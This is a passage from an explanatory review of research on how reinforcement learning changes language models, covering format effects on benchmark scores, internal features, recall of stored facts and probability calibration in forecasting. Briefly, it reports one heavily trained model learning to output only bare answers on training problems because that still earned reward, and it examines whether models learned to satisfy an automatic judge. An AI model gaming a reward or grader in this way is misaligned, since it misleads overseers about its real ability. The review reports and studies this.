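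Memorised test problems are another possible cause. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because both models in *Mirage or Method?* improved on the Operation problems with random rewards, although neither could complete any of those problems word for word.

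Part of the gain may also come from an artificially low starting point. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template, which marks where each speaker's text begins and ends, greatly lowered the Qwen models' scores before RL. RL could then raise the score just by getting the model used to the template. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained very little from the same training.

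The model's state before RL matters even when the training data are identical. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The results differed, and the quality of the sampled answers can't explain why.

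### Inside a small model

Most of these studies examine only the models' answers, but Du and colleagues tracked changes inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct across 13 checkpoints from a 600-step GRPO run. They trained a single fixed sparse autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints, so that even a feature that appeared only during training could have its own entry in the autoencoder's dictionary.

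Of the 12,288 features in layer 27, near the model's output, only about ten changed substantially. Those that strengthened responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical notation, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. Those that weakened responded to connecting text and to the objects and units mentioned in the problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps. The largest change in layer 27 was more than four times the largest in layer 6.

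The choice of layer probably makes formatting more prominent, because the last layers of a network largely determine which token comes next. The autoencoder also failed to reconstruct about half of the variance in the activity, which could have included a subtle change to the model's representation of quantities.

Du and colleagues tested whether the strengthened features affected the answers by adding the features' directions to the original model's activity while it answered. They gave the results a strict score, which required the rewarded format, and a lenient score, which did not.

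| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the rewarded format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Du and colleagues summarise this as recovering around 80% of RL's gain, but they don't show how they calculated the figure, and it is easy to misread. On the strict score, adding the features recovered slightly more than the whole gain. This score depends heavily on format, and the share of answers in the right format rose more than sixfold. On the lenient score, RL had gained only 3.3 points, well within the margin of error. The experiment is convincing evidence that a few features can reproduce the change in format, but we can learn little from it about how RL improves mathematical reasoning, because this run hardly improved it.

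The longer run mentioned earlier did raise lenient accuracy, from 30.0% to 40.8% over 2,000 more steps. The first run had levelled off because its learning rate was falling towards zero, so Du and colleagues kept the rate constant this time. Strict accuracy also reached 40.8%, because nearly every answer was now in the right format. It had started at 5.0%, and about 11 of the 36 points gained came from more correct answers and the other 25 from better formatting.

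Du and colleagues then asked whether the model could have solved the newly solved problems before RL. They used a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and found 29 school-level word problems that it got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token but solved after RL. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the original model, every problem had at least one correct answer. On average, 23.5% of the samples were correct, so these problems were not very hard for the model even before RL, and competition problems would have been a more demanding test.

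Giving the original model a few solved examples in the prompt raised its accuracy on school-level problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the 76.0% it reached after RL. On the harder problems in MATH-500, the examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%. Prompting thus reproduced nearly all of RL's gain on the easier problems but only about a third of it on the harder ones. Better prompts might close more of the gap, but the results on harder problems leave more room for a real improvement in reasoning.

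Du and colleagues identified a separate group of features, associated with arithmetic, that seems to contribute to that improvement. Removing these features from the RL model lowered its lenient accuracy on school-level problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features made almost no difference. Adding the arithmetic features to the original model recovered only 6 points of a 34-point gain. They stayed active throughout a solution in the RL model but faded in the original. RL seems to have helped the model keep using a computation it already had. This is more than a surface change but not a better model of the world, since removing the features hardly affected general-knowledge or logic questions.

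Heavy training can produce narrow learning. One heavily trained model learned to give only the answer on its training problems, which still earned the reward, and the average length of its solutions to them fell from 205 tokens to 9. It continued to write full solutions to other problems.

### Stronger and more varied connections

A study of larger models found broader changes. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair had learned from example solutions, and the other had received further training. They treated each network as a graph in which every component sends its output to later ones, and estimated how much each connection mattered. For a connection that carries output O into a later state H, the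 estimate is

I(O, H) = −⟨∇_H L, O⟩

where L is the model's loss on its own answer and ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. This approximates how much the loss would rise if the connection were removed, without having to remove each one in turn.

Three of the pairs used GRPO or PPO, an older algorithm that relies on a critic, and their connections generally became stronger and more varied in strength. On one set of competition problems, with the longest stretch of text analysed, average strength rose by about 7% in the DeepSeek-Math pair and 13% in the Mistral pair. The fourth pair used DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, and showed no consistent increase in strength. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling, because online RL exposes a model to many of its own solutions. This is only a reasonable guess, because there was a single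 DPO pair and it was built on a different model.

These results are compatible with those of Du and colleagues, because a network could strengthen many connections slightly while only a few features near its output change a lot. The stronger connections aren't evidence of new ability, because the study included only problems that both models in a pair had solved. RL changed how the models arrived at answers they could already give, but the study doesn't show what the extra activity represents.

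### Transfer to other subjects

If training on mathematics improved something general, it should also raise scores on other tasks. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, GRPO on mathematics raised Qwen3-14B's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 27.7% to 53.8%, and its average on four other reasoning benchmarks from about 30% to 51%. Much of the gain on other reasoning came from a planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The two SFT models did slightly better on that test, which suggests that the original model had mainly failed to answer in the expected way. Without the planning test, RL's average gain on the other reasoning benchmarks falls from 21 points to under 10, and the SFT models show almost no gain.

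The remaining RL gains in accuracy were 15 points on difficult science questions, 11 on coding, and less than 3 on medical questions. One would expect this if the model had become better at reasoning but had learned few new facts, though three benchmarks are limited evidence.

Huan and colleagues also measured internal drift. They reduced the activity in each layer to its two main directions of variation, averaged over the layers, and calculated how far this average moved during training. On mathematics, the distance was 8.5 for RL and about 20 for each SFT model. On tasks that require little reasoning, it was 36.9 for RL, 38.2 for one SFT model and 113.7 for the other. On these tasks, the first SFT model drifted hardly any further than the RL model but, as described earlier, did far worse. The amount of drift, at least as measured here, can't explain why the RL model kept its abilities and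 this SFT model appeared to lose them.

Format is a serious problem for all such comparisons. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gave multiple-choice questions about other subjects to published models trained by RL on mathematics. The study used common scoring programs, some of which read only answers in a special box. RL had taught the models to use the box more often. In one example, the original model and the RL model both correctly chose option B, but only the RL model got credit, because the original had written its answer in an ordinary sentence.

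Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that accepted a clearly stated answer in either form. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain from RL fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain came from format. The share was 77% when language models scored the answers instead, and 79% even when the prompt asked for the box. On ordinary mathematics problems, both the original and the RL models almost always used the box, and scoring only the boxed answers showed almost no format gain.

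These percentages apply to particular scoring programs, and Lyu did not rescore the benchmarks that Huan and colleagues used. The remaining 4 points could reflect real transfer. But a model can appear to know more biology or history after RL training on mathematics when it has mostly learned where to write its answer.

### What small models and short runs can show

Wen and colleagues note that most of this research uses models with at most 32 billion parameters because RL is expensive. The most detailed analysis of a model's internals studied a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Du and colleagues found similar formatting features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their tests of whether particular features caused the improvement were inconclusive at those sizes.

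Format probably accounts for a smaller share of the improvement as models get better at following instructions. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models that Lyu examined, almost none of the gain came from format, because the original model already put its answer in the box when asked. This pair was also trained with a different recipe, so size may not be the reason. Frontier developers generally start RL from models that can follow a requested format, so formatting probably doesn't account for most of their gains.

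It is harder to predict how the limits on new ability change with scale. A stronger model has more existing ability for RL to elicit, but it also solves hard problems often enough to learn from them through RL, which may help it solve still harder ones. Runs of a few hundred steps on one small set of problems would show little of this process. Yue and colleagues' results are good evidence about the RL recipes they tested, but they don't establish a limit for larger models trained for longer on more varied tasks.

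## Training on factual questions: recall of facts already stored

Factual questions, unlike most mathematics problems, test what a model knows about the world. A model can't work out who composed a song from the question alone, so if it answers correctly, it must have stored the answer, inferred it from other facts, or guessed. If RL improves a model's answers about facts that never came up in RL training, the rewards can't have supplied those facts, so they most likely came from pretraining.

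### Facts that models store but don't produce

This explanation only works if models hold facts that they fail to give as answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and defined knowledge as

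K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The score can be external, such as the probability the model gives to an answer, or internal, such as the output of a linear probe trained on other questions to recognise correct answers. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external one. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best external score's (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama).

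The researchers asked Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. It never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer first. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. The researchers had to add the right answer to the list of candidates themselves, so this is evidence that the model can recognise the fact, which is easier than recalling it.

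Larger models also fail to recall some of the facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could answer four separate questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% without written reasoning.

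The definitions exaggerate this gap. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would be counted as storing 99% of facts but knowing only 66%. But the failures were not random, because recall depended on how popular the page was. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of facts from popular pages and 94.5% from unpopular ones, while its recall of stored facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%. When allowed to reason first, reasoning models recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. Even strong models therefore seem able to get considerably better at recalling facts they already store.

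### RL on short answers

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested whether RL can improve recall when a model writes no reasoning. They trained three models with GRPO to answer each question with a single short phrase. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. A 72-billion-parameter model judged whether each answer matched the reference in meaning, so different wordings could count as correct. The researchers removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question.

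They compared RL with three other methods. SFT trained the model on the reference answers, and DPO trained it on fixed pairs of right and wrong answers. In rejection fine-tuning, the model repeatedly sampled answers and was then trained on the correct ones by SFT. The table gives percentage accuracy on three question sets. Natural Questions (NQ) consists of real Google searches, PopQA covers many obscure people and works, and SimpleQA is deliberately hard.

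| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, NQ | OLMo-2-7B, NQ | Qwen2.5-7B, NQ | Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 17.0 | 5.4 |
| SFT | 29.5 | 25.4 | 23.7 | 22.1 | 5.4 |
| DPO | 30.5 | 23.1 | 22.9 | 17.8 | 5.1 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.3 | 27.0 | 21.2 | 5.5 |
| RL | 46.4 | 36.9 | 34.1 | 22.3 | 4.7 |

RL produced large gains on Natural Questions, and these persisted in bigger models, with Qwen2.5-72B improving from 34.6% to 49.6%. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the original model hardly helped, and asking it to reason step by step helped less than RL did. On SimpleQA, where the models almost never answered correctly to begin with, no method made a meaningful difference.

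RL's advantage over SFT was much smaller on PopQA, where SFT achieved 73% to 96% of RL's gain, depending on the model. PopQA repeats a few kinds of question, such as a book's genre or a person's occupation, so a model may be able to improve a lot by learning which answers are common.

SFT may also be a weak baseline because it can damage recall. It trains a model to give the reference answer whether or not the model can retrieve it. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that SFT on true but little-known facts reduced accuracy on other questions by 5% to 10%. They prove that such training can teach a model to ignore the name in the question and give a generic, plausible answer. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that after SFT on facts they didn't know, models forgot facts they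 had known well. RL avoids this problem because it reinforces only correct answers that the model itself has produced.

### Which facts RL recovers

To find out which mistakes RL corrected, Yang and colleagues took the test questions that each original model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, and sampled 128 answers to each question from that model. On Natural Questions, RL corrected about 84% of the mistakes where at least 65 of the 128 samples were right, about 52% where 9 to 16 were right, and 6% to 13% where none was right.

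RL therefore mostly recovered answers that the models already gave some of the time. The pass@k results support this. After RL, the models did about as well with one or two attempts as they had with 16 or 32 before it, and most of the gap between the original and trained models had disappeared at 256 attempts each. Lucky guesses at years or countries probably contribute to this convergence.

Yang and colleagues grouped the training questions by how often the original model answered them correctly in 128 attempts, then trained a separate model on an equal number of questions from each group. The questions it never answered correctly made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from training on the full set. Training on questions it answered correctly 3 to 64 times produced 70% of that gain, and training on easier questions produced 31%.

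This is compatible with GRPO getting no signal from a question when every sampled answer is wrong, because a model can miss an answer 128 times without its probability being zero. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 28% chance of never appearing in 128 samples. In training, the model gave five answers to each question in each of eight passes through the data. Even if the probability stayed at 1%, the correct answer would have a 33% chance of appearing at least once in those 40 attempts. If one of the five answers was correct, it would get an advantage of +2, and each of the four wrong answers would get −0.5. Training on other questions could also raise the correct answer's probability. This fits the puzzle-game experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, where the number of groups containing a success, rather than the number of attempts, predicted when RL would do more than reweight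 existing behaviour.

The percentages for the three groups add up to 184%, so they are not shares of a total. They show that a model can learn much of the same thing through RL on quite different sets of questions. None of the sets contained the test facts, so what the model learned must be fairly general. It could be a better way of retrieving facts, or a better idea of what kind of answer scores well.

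### Recall or answer conventions

Yang and colleagues compared their automatic judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 100 answers from before RL and 100 from after. The judge never accepted an answer that people rejected, which is good evidence that the model did not learn to fool the judge during RL. But the judge also rejected some answers that people accepted, more often before RL than after.

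| | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by people | 56 | 64 | 8 |
| Accepted by the judge | 45 | 59 | 14 |

In this sample, almost half of the measured gain came from correct answers becoming easier for the judge to recognise. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate, but the same effect could explain some of the questions that the original model was recorded as never answering correctly. If the model gave the right answer in a form that the judge always rejected, the researchers would have counted 128 failures.

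One result suggests that conventions aren't the main cause of the gain. When the reward required the exact wording of a reference answer, Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions rose only to 32.1%. If the gain came mainly from learning the preferred wording, a reward for that wording should have worked better. However, exact matches are rarer, so the model had fewer successes to learn from.

When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, accuracy rose for every pair that did not involve SimpleQA. This rules out habits that are useful on only one dataset. But the model could still have learned habits that work across datasets, because the datasets all reward short answers that name one thing and the experiments used the same judge throughout. It could also have learned to favour common answers, because the researchers removed overlapping facts but kept test questions that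 had the same answer as a training question about something else.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, separate wording from recall more clearly. They used RL to train GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions from TriviaQA, this time letting it reason before answering. The reward was 1 for an exact match with a reference answer and 0.5 for an answer that only contained the reference, with a 0.1 penalty for failing to use the required answer tags. Their strict score required an exact match. For their lenient score, another model extracted the main answer, and it counted as correct if it contained a reference answer.

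| Test set | Strict, before | Strict, after | Lenient, before | Lenient, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% | 63.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% | 17.0% | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 4.1% |

On TriviaQA, the strict score rose by 27.1 points and the lenient score by 9.9, so roughly two thirds of the strict gain came from wording. The proportion was similar on Natural Questions, even though the model had trained only on TriviaQA. The lenient gains on the first three test sets were statistically significant, so some improvement in recall transferred, but it was much smaller than the strict gains.

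SFT on the model's own correct reasoning raised the lenient score on TriviaQA by 3.7 points. SFT on the reference answers alone cut recall to about 26%, though part of this fall came from losing the reasoning step. The original model scored 45.2% when the researchers stopped it from reasoning.

### Facts the model always got wrong

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, designed a stricter test of whether RL improves access to unrelated facts. They counted how often the subject and answer of each PopQA question occurred close together in Dolma, an open collection of pretraining text. They chose 731 questions for training whose subject and answer never occurred close together, and 208 for testing where they did so more than 100 times. Qwen3-8B-Instruct had failed every question in both sets three times. The two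 sets also covered different relations, such as directors and genres in training and composers and capitals in testing.

RL on the first set raised accuracy on the second from 0% to 10.1% (21 questions). SFT on the same training questions raised it to 0.96% (two questions). A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reached 7.05% after RL and 0.64% after SFT.

The starting score of 0% is misleading on its own, because the researchers chose test questions that the model had failed. A model that answers a question correctly 20% of the time has a 51% chance of failing it three times in a row, so the question could easily end up in the test set. If asked many such questions again, the model would get about 20% of them right without any training. The experiment therefore needs a comparison that goes through the same selection, which the SFT model provides.

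SFT is an imperfect control because it may have damaged the model's recall and so hidden some of this rebound. Zhang and colleagues also tested several milder forms of training on the 8-billion-parameter model, which makes the comparison more convincing.

| Method | Source of training answers | Wrong answers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reference answers | None used | 0.96% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, static | Original model | Discarded | 2.40% |
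| Rejection fine-tuning, iterated | Current model, every batch | Discarded | 9.62% |
| GRPO, static | Original model | Penalised | 3.37% |
| GRPO, refreshed | Current model, once per pass through the data | Penalised | 7.69% |
| GRPO, online | Current model, every update | Penalised | 10.1% |

Both static methods trained on the original model's own answers but scored below 4%. A rebound from the selection is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 10.1%, although testing the untrained model again would have settled this directly.

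The training and test questions are also not completely separate. Nearly half of the test questions ask who composed something, and many training questions ask who wrote, directed or produced something, so the model could have learned a way of answering questions about creative works. But it could not have learned the composers' names from the training set, so it presumably learned most of the additional correct answers during pretraining.

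### Does penalising wrong answers matter?

The two studies disagree about why RL works better than fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues credit both repeated sampling and the penalty for wrong answers, because rejection fine-tuning scored 7 to 12 points lower than RL on Natural Questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the penalty adds little once sampling is repeated, since iterated rejection fine-tuning almost matched online GRPO.

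The two studies implemented rejection fine-tuning differently. In the first, the model sampled five answers per question, learned from one correct answer to each question it had solved, and sampled new answers only after a full pass through the data. In the second, it sampled new answers for every batch. The GRPO results in the table suggest that training on older samples reduces accuracy somewhat, so part of the loss that the first study attributed to the missing penalty may have come from older samples. Keeping one correct answer per solved question also gives easy and hard questions equal weight, while GRPO gives a rare success a much larger advantage than a common one.

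The second study matched its methods more carefully but had much less data. Online GRPO beat iterated rejection fine-tuning by one question out of 208, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.85 to +4.81 points, so the penalty could account for almost half of RL's gain without the experiment detecting it. The first study used 3,300 test questions and found a consistent gap in three models. Rerunning that experiment with new samples for every batch would show how much of the gap remains.

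### How access might improve

If RL teaches a model how to look for facts, good instructions should provide some of the same benefit. Zhang and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with reasoning models from the same families. One of their test questions was what medical code 57.95 means. DeepSeek-V3 chose an eye procedure when it answered directly. When prompted to recall the structure of the coding system first, it placed category 57 among bladder operations and correctly chose the replacement of a urinary catheter.

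On a benchmark of such codes, this kind of prompt raised DeepSeek-V3 from 54.1% to 71.7% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 77.8% to 79.2%, which narrowed the gap between them from 23.7 points to 7.5. Much of the knowledge V3 seemed to lack was evidently already in the model. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of RL, because the released models differ in other parts of their training. R1 also reasons before it answers even when the prompt asks for a direct answer, so part of the original gap comes from the benefit of reasoning. Asking for an explanation had already cut the gap to 15.8 points.

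*Thinking to Recall* (2026) proposes two reasons why reasoning helps with such simple facts. The extra tokens give the network more computation before it answers, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. RL could teach a model to do more of this, but Ma and Hewitt found no obvious improvement in the content of their model's reasoning. After RL, the model often just reached the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model went through several wrong names, while the trained model immediately wrote "Rudyard Kipling".

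A separate experiment suggests how recall could improve without better reasoning. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) used supervised training on small models, mostly one with 410 million parameters. One copy was first trained on the capitals of invented countries in five forms, such as questions and commands, while another was trained on them only as plain statements. Both then learned new capitals from identical statements. When asked for the new capitals in the form of a list entry, the first copy was right 97.7% of the time and the second 0%.

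The second copy had still learned the facts, because it completed the original statements almost perfectly. Adding one fixed direction to its activations just before the answer raised its accuracy on list entries from 0% to 92.1%. The ability to retrieve facts also transferred between subjects. Learning about currencies in the first stage helped with capitals later, and so did learning incorrect capitals. A small change to a shared retrieval step can therefore make many unrelated facts retrievable, as one would expect if RL improves recall of facts it never trained on. These models received no RL, so this is only a possible mechanism.

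Zhang and colleagues looked for such a change inside Qwen2.5-32B. They gave the base model and its later versions 100 questions about medical codes, along with the same facts written as statements, and compared the models' activations at the last token. They conclude that later training changes how a model processes questions and leaves its representations of facts intact. But the difference between questions and statements is small. The reasoning version's average cosine similarity to the base model was 0.950 for questions and 0.961 for statements, or angles of about 18° and 16°. For the instruction-tuned version, the similarities were 0.966 and 0.976.

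The statements also contain the answer, so the model doesn't have to retrieve it. Their similarity is therefore weak evidence about whether the stored fact has changed. Because the comparison used released models, it doesn't isolate the effect of RL. The result is compatible with better access to stored facts, but the experiments on held-out questions are much stronger evidence.

### Better access and the world model

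RL changes some of a model's stored content. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six models with GRPO on factual questions and collected false statements that GRPO had rewarded because the reasoning containing them led to a correct answer. The researchers turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and checked how often the model chose it later in training. On TriviaQA, this rate rose by 4.0 points for the rewarded statements but didn't rise for false statements from questions outside the training set. The models learned statements they had immediately retracted just as strongly as the others.

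RL can presumably write true facts into a model in the same way. A model that is rewarded for guessing that a book is a thriller has learned something about that book. This could explain some of the improvement on training questions, but not the recall of facts that were absent from the RL training. RL seems to improve access to those facts by raising the probability of answers the model already gave occasionally and by making retrieval more effective in general. The size of the effect also depends on the starting model. Atmakuru and Goyal began their TriviaQA runs from models that had already had extensive post-training, and accuracy on new questions rose by only 3.2 points on average.

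Under the definition used here, better recall mostly does not count as a better world model. If the distance model recalls Kampala's coordinates more often, it will give better answers, but its representation of where Kampala lies will be unchanged. However, the definition also requires the network to use a representation for more than one task, and better access could help meet that condition. A model that could previously use Kampala's position only to complete a sentence from an encyclopaedia might now use it to estimate distances and directions. That would improve how the world model functions without making its content more accurate.

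The recall experiments don't test this, because nearly all their questions ask for a fact directly. A better test would train a model to recall cities' coordinates and then ask which of two cities is farther east, without letting it write the coordinates down. Researchers could also apply the probe from Gekhman and colleagues before and after RL. If the model's answers improved while the probe's ranking stayed the same, RL would have helped the model express hidden knowledge. If the probe also ranked answers about untrained facts more accurately, RL would have changed more than the model's access to stored facts.

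## Training on estimates and forecasts: calibration and information

A language model can't recall the outcome of an event that took place after its pretraining ended, so forecasting such events tests more than recall of stored facts. But RL can improve the scores of a model's forecasts without adding any information about the world to them, if it mainly teaches the model how confident to be.

### Calibration and resolution

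The most common score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The score splits into three parts. Suppose a forecaster gives probability p_k to n_k events, a share o_k of which happen. If there are N events in total and a share o of them happen, then

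Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k(p_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term, reliability, measures calibration. Despite the name, a lower value is better, and it is zero when events happen exactly as often as the forecaster says. The second term, resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the events, so the forecaster can't change it.

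A forecaster might give a 90% chance to events that happen 70% of the time and, equally often, a 10% chance to events that happen 30% of the time.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% and 30%, for the same two groups | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 80% and 20%, for two better-separated groups | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

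This forecaster knows something useful but is so overconfident that the score is no better than that of someone who knows nothing. Saying 70% and 30% instead improves the score to 0.21 with no new information. To reach 0.16, the forecaster has to get better at telling which events will happen, which takes either more information or better use of the information at hand.

*Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a study of how new words spread, describes the opposite case, in which forecasts stayed almost perfectly calibrated while their resolution fell by about 15%. This drop nearly halved their advantage over always forecasting the same probability. The study also warns that the three terms need not add up exactly to the original score when researchers group continuous probabilities into bins.

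### The control that RL has to beat

A simple formula can correct the overconfident forecaster. Platt scaling adjusts each probability p to a new value p′ with

log(p′/(1 − p′)) = a log(p/(1 − p)) + b

where researchers choose a and b to fit events whose outcomes they know. In the example, a = 0.39 and b = 0 turn 90% into 70% and 10% into 30%. As long as a is positive, the correction is monotone, meaning that it never changes which of two events the model considers more likely. It therefore can't add information. If RL improves a model's score no more than Platt scaling improves the original model's, there is little reason to think that RL taught the model anything about the events.

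Few studies include this control. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for comparisons between RL and an external correction with the same model, data and computing budget. The closest example is a biology study by Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, which built about 96,000 training questions. Each asked whether an experiment would support a hypothesis, such as that a drug raises a gene's activity in one type of cancer cell. The model saw up to 16 related results and gave a probability. Half of the hypotheses were supported, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

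Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about three quarters of the time (AUCs of 0.752 and 0.737, where guessing gives 0.5), but their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25. Like the overconfident forecaster, they had useful information but stated poor probabilities, though theirs were typically too low.

Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with RL, using the Brier score as the reward, and both its calibration and its ranking improved. Platt scaling, which cannot change the ranking, achieved nearly the same calibration. So RL taught the model more than how to use the probability scale, at least for these kinds of experiment. Platt scaling is a fair control for what RL taught because both methods require known outcomes, although Igoe and colleagues argue that this requirement prevents scaling from replacing training.

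Igoe and colleagues measured how far each new piece of evidence moved the model's log odds, and compared this with the change that the outcomes justified. When the original model answered without reasoning, its updates were about eight times too large. After RL they were nearly the right size, with a ratio of justified to actual change of 0.89, where 1 is ideal. But the same control, Platt scaling, would shrink every update about eightfold with a = 0.13, so this result alone doesn't show that RL improved the model's judgement of evidence.

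The original model was also inconsistent. When a supporting result and a conflicting one were shown together, their combined effect differed from the sum of their separate effects by 7.54 decibans (a unit of log odds). RL reduced this difference to under 1 deciban. Multiplying 7.54 by 0.13 gives 0.98, so rescaling alone could account for most of this improvement as well.

Rescaling can't explain every finding. Of the models tested, the RL model's weighting of evidence agreed best with biologists' ranking of results by relevance. A uniform rescaling would leave that agreement unchanged. The agreement was still modest, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37.

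Igoe and colleagues also tested transfer, but with a supervised classifier built on the same starting model instead of RL. They trained it on two of their three kinds of data (drug effects, gene knockouts and genetic associations) and tested it on the third. Calibration transferred, but the ability to rank hypotheses did not. The calibration result may be partly an artefact, because half of the hypotheses in each dataset were supported. A model that learned to keep its average forecast near 50% would look calibrated on all three.

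### Why dividing by the spread makes forecasts extreme

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. Bereket and Leskovec found in 2025 that standard GRPO breaks this property by dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model makes eight forecasts, four of 70% and four of 100%. The reward is minus the squared error. If the event happens, the 100% forecasts earn 0 and the 70% forecasts earn −0.09. If it doesn't, they earn −1 and −0.49. On average, a forecast of 100% earns −0.30 and a forecast of 70% earns −0.21, so the reward favours the correct probability. The table shows the advantage that the algorithm gives to the 100% forecasts.

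| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without dividing by the spread | +0.045 | −0.255 | −0.045 |
| Dividing by the spread | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Division removes the difference in size between a small gain and a large loss, so all that matters is how often a forecast comes out ahead. When an event is more likely than not, the higher forecast comes out ahead more often. Training therefore pushes forecasts towards 0% and 100%.

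*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in practice. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. Later forecasting experiments have generally left the division out.

A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee good calibration either. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports that directly optimising the probabilities of a 4-billion-parameter model reduced its calibration error from 5.1 to 3.9 points. Ordinary policy gradients on sampled answers gave similar decision scores but didn't improve calibration.

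### Forecasting a prediction market's questions

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability. The first runs used 10,000 questions, and later runs added 100,000 computer-generated ones. The model saw each question only once, because repeated passes taught it the outcomes of the training questions instead of how to forecast.

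The test set contained 1,265 questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had been settled. The table compares several forecasters. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After RL without division by the spread | 0.192 | 0.054 |
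| After RL with another algorithm (ReMax), combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

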